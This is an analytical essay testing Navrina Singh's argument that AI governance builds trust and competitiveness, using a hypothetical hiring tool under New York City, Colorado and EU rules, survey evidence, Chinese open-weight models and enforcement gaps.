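At the Washington summit on 17 September 2025, Singh told Axios that the United States could not compete with China if businesses and consumers did not trust the US safety framework. She said that if people discussed AI innovation without discussing governance and trust, "we should really count ourselves out". The Trump administration and many AI leaders were arguing that American companies needed loose guardrails to keep up.

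Singh's argument depends on several claims that could be wrong. A company might use an AI system it distrusts because its competitors already use AI. Governance might produce paperwork without making anyone more confident. Even if governance builds confidence, American companies could use it to approve Chinese models.

### Example: a hiring tool in Colorado, New York City and Germany

Suppose a US company buys an AI tool that scores job applicants and uses it to fill posts in Colorado, New York City and Germany. Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed none of this deployer's legal duties, because the order had only directed the Department of Labor to provide guidance on hiring. Federal civil rights law still prohibits the company from discriminating, whether a person or a program does the screening.

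New York City's Local Law 144 is in force now. Before using the tool, the company must get an independent bias audit, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool, and it must repeat the audit every year, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The city can penalize the company for each day it does not comply.

Colorado's duties start on 1 January 2027. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, which xAI and the Justice Department challenged in court, but replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties mostly concern openness and appeal, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The company will have to tell applicants that it is using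 the tool. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the company will have 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. Applicants will be able to correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

In Germany, the AI Act's main duties for such tools take effect later. The Act classes many hiring systems as high-risk, and the obligations for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the delay covers certain uses in employment. EU data protection law and German anti-discrimination law already apply.

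A governance programme of the kind Singh recommends would begin by listing the tool in a register of the company's AI systems. Singh told Fortune that many organisations do not know everywhere they use AI. Staff adopt tools without approval, and even approved projects may be missing from the central list. For example, a recruiter might have switched on a ranking feature in software the company already owned, and the company cannot warn applicants about the feature if it does not know it is in use.

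The company would then make someone, probably in its personnel department, responsible for the tool and give them the authority to suspend it. That person needs to understand how the tool works. "You can't govern something you don't use or understand," Singh said.

The company next tests the tool for bias. Suppose the tool passes 60 of 200 men to a recruiter, but only 36 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 18%, so women advance at 0.6 times the rate of men. New York City's audits report this kind of ratio, and under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 was a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires the audit but sets no minimum ratio, so the company has to decide what to do about a bad result. It could stop using the tool, ask the vendor which inputs cause the gap, or check whether the tool measures something the job requires. In Germany, even running the test raises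 a legal question, because it may require sensitive personal data. Orrick notes that the amendment to the AI Act made this easier by extending the legal basis for some bias checks.

The company would also ask the vendor about the tool's training data, known limitations and any earlier tests. From January, Colorado will require developers to give deployers documentation on the training data and limitations, and instructions for human review. Until then, the company depends on its contract and the vendor's goodwill for this information. It should also reread that contract, because Colorado's law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of such tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The company may therefore be unable to pass the cost of its own mistakes to the vendor.

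Finally, the company would keep monitoring the results. If a vendor updates its model or a new advertisement attracts different applicants, last spring's ratio would no longer describe the tool. An annual audit could miss such a change for months. Singh told McKinsey that this step "is never done".

The example supports Singh's claim that companies need governance even where AI regulation recedes. Colorado dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but a rejected applicant can still sue under existing anti-discrimination law, and the new act sets out how courts divide fault between developer and deployer. A company that stopped testing would save some money but still face the lawsuit. Much of the reason to test comes from the older law, so the example does not show that governance would be as useful where a mistake carried no legal risk, such as in choosing pictures for an internal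 newsletter.

### Does distrust slow adoption?

Singh also claims that companies keep AI out of important work until they trust it. Distrust is a plausible obstacle, and the AI Action Plan also assumed it was one. Singh and Ray's essay cites an Edelman survey of public trust, but this is only indirect evidence about companies, because people can distrust AI and still work for, or buy from, companies that use it.

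Sedgwick, a company that manages risks and claims for businesses, surveyed 300 senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies about their readiness for AI. Estrada reported that only 14% said their companies were fully ready to deploy it. The leaders ranked the rapid pace of change as the biggest challenge, followed by carrying out governance and managing data privacy. Regulatory uncertainty was another major hurdle.

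These answers give Singh's argument some support, since concerns about privacy are partly concerns about trust. But the leaders also named governance itself as a difficulty. The survey doesn't show whether they meant that poor governance was holding AI back, as Singh would expect, or that governance was slow and burdensome.

But at the same Fortune conference, Singh also said that a company not using AI would be "pretty irrelevant" within 18 to 24 months. If executives believe that, the pressure to adopt AI will lead many to deploy systems they do not fully trust.

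That happened with OpenClaw, a free AI agent that manages people's email and calendars. *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes how it spread rapidly in January 2026. Users gave it full access to their systems. Within days, researchers found serious security flaws and more than 230 malicious add-ons in its official registry. Some businesses have since banned it. Distrust slowed OpenClaw's adoption only among businesses, and only after the flaws came to light.

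### Does governance improve results?

Several studies link governance to greater use of AI or better results from it. In the most recent, on the credit industry, organisations with good governance were nearly three times as likely to report a high impact from AI as those with minimal governance, according to The Datatech Times' *GICP study links AI governance to credit sector outcomes* (2026). Deloitte's *AI at a crossroads*, an older survey of companies in Asia and the Pacific, associated mature governance with 28% more staff using AI. It also found that organisations with mature governance were three times as likely to use AI in areas such as research, operations and customer service.

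Both results are correlations, and at least two other explanations fit them. A large, well-run lender is likely to have better data and more engineers as well as better governance, and any of these could improve its results. Wider use of AI could also lead companies to adopt governance, because a company that uses AI in ten departments needs governance more than one that uses it in two. The credit study is also limited because the organisations judged their own results, and people who have invested in governance may be inclined to see a benefit.

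A company that introduced governance in some departments before others would provide better evidence. If the early departments put more AI projects into use and had fewer failures than similar departments still without governance, governance would be the likely cause.

Sedgwick's survey suggests that formal structures alone achieve little. Of its respondents, 70% said their companies had an AI risk committee, but only 14% considered their companies fully ready for AI, so at least four in five companies with committees were not considered fully ready. Singh's explanation is that companies must change how they work, not just set up formal structures. That is reasonable, but it makes her claim harder to test. If a company with a governance programme gets poor results, she can say the programme was not thorough enough. Her claim would be easier to check if she said in advance which practices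 should produce which results, and how soon.

The executive summary of IAPP's *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025) states that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations". Credo AI's Evi Fuelle signed the report's foreword with IAPP's head of research, so the report is not independent support for Singh.

Singh has also made more specific claims about sales. Credo AI (2025) quoted her in a December 2025 post as saying that governance throughout a system's life "accelerates transactions, shortens procurement timelines and ultimately boosts top line performance". The claim about procurement is plausible because large customers often question a supplier about its AI before they buy, and a supplier that already has test results and records can answer sooner. This helps companies that sell AI products, but the employer with the hiring tool is a buyer and would gain mainly by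 avoiding mistakes.

### Do cheap Chinese models undermine the claim about China?

Nguyen makes a more careful version of Singh's argument about China, in which the AI market is splitting in two. Chinese systems do well where price matters most, while systems checked by independent experts sell for more in fields such as healthcare, finance and government, where failure has serious consequences. Buyers in Europe and other allied markets do not accept the Chinese state's certificates as proof of safety. If Nguyen is right, trust would help American companies in part of the market and do little for them elsewhere. Nguyen gives no sales figures to show that buyers pay more for checked systems.

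American companies' choices are a problem for Singh's argument. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that US start-ups and large companies were adopting downloadable Chinese models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as the report's examples. The companies liked the models because they were cheap, performed well and were easy to customise. The chairs considered this a security risk.

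Singh could reply that these companies may have tested the models thoroughly before using them. A company can also run a downloaded model on its own computers, which keeps its data away from the developer. But then governance would be helping a Chinese developer win American customers, because good governance lets a company use any model that passes its checks. Trust can speed up the use of AI in the United States without helping American developers stay ahead, but Singh treats the two as the same when she warns about losing to China.

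### Can voluntary governance work without enforcement?

Singh argues that companies should govern their AI whatever the law says, a position she can hold while also wanting stricter laws. The obvious objection to voluntary governance is that nobody can make a company do it, or do it honestly. Singh partly agrees, since she doubts voluntary commitments and has asked Congress for a disclosure law.

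Regulation can also fail for lack of enforcement. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In practice, following the law was close to voluntary for many employers in the city. But the comptroller could identify the failures because the law set a standard to check against, and the city can still start imposing penalties.

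Customers and insurers could enforce some governance without a new law. Nguyen proposes that large companies refuse to buy from AI vendors that cannot show they meet agreed requirements, and that insurers consider AI safeguards when they set prices. This could work well between businesses, because a buyer can turn down a deal.

An applicant the hiring tool rejects has much less power. The applicant is not a party to the contract between employer and vendor, and may not know the tool exists. The employer may never notice a good candidate it wrongly turned away, so it has little commercial reason to correct the error. Colorado's law will give that applicant an explanation and a chance to have a person review the decision. A company could offer the same voluntarily, but it could withdraw the offer when budgets were tight. Singh's argument from trust is therefore strongest when the people an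 AI system harms are customers who can see the harm and leave.

Nguyen's main precedent, American aviation, also suggests a larger role for government than Singh's argument does. Aviation gained the world's trust partly through independent crash investigations by a federal agency and a protected system for reporting near misses. Airlines initially opposed the reporting requirements. Nguyen wants a similar voluntary reporting system for AI, but notes that only Congress could give companies the legal protection they would need to use it.

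### Does Singh's commercial interest undermine her advice?

Singh's company, Credo AI, sells the kind of governance she recommends, and its marketing claims more than the evidence supports. On its page for an October 2026 conference, *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, the company calls governance "the only path" to trusting AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Independent audits, regulation and a long record of safe use can also give people reasons to trust a system.

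Singh's practical advice is easier to separate from the software she sells. She told McKinsey that a company should ask where it uses AI, how it measures the risks, who is accountable, and whether it has the tools to do all this at scale. Only the last question gives a company a reason to buy software like hers. A company with one hiring tool could manage with a spreadsheet, a statistician and a lawyer, but a bank with hundreds of AI systems would struggle to keep track of them by hand and might well need to buy software.

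Singh told Intercontinental Exchange that trustworthy AI was not the mission of any one company. She said she wanted businesses to adopt governance because they cared about trust, before a failure brought in regulators or angry customers. Her evidence that governance speeds adoption comes largely from her own clients, such as PepsiCo, and companies that pay for governance software probably already believed in it.
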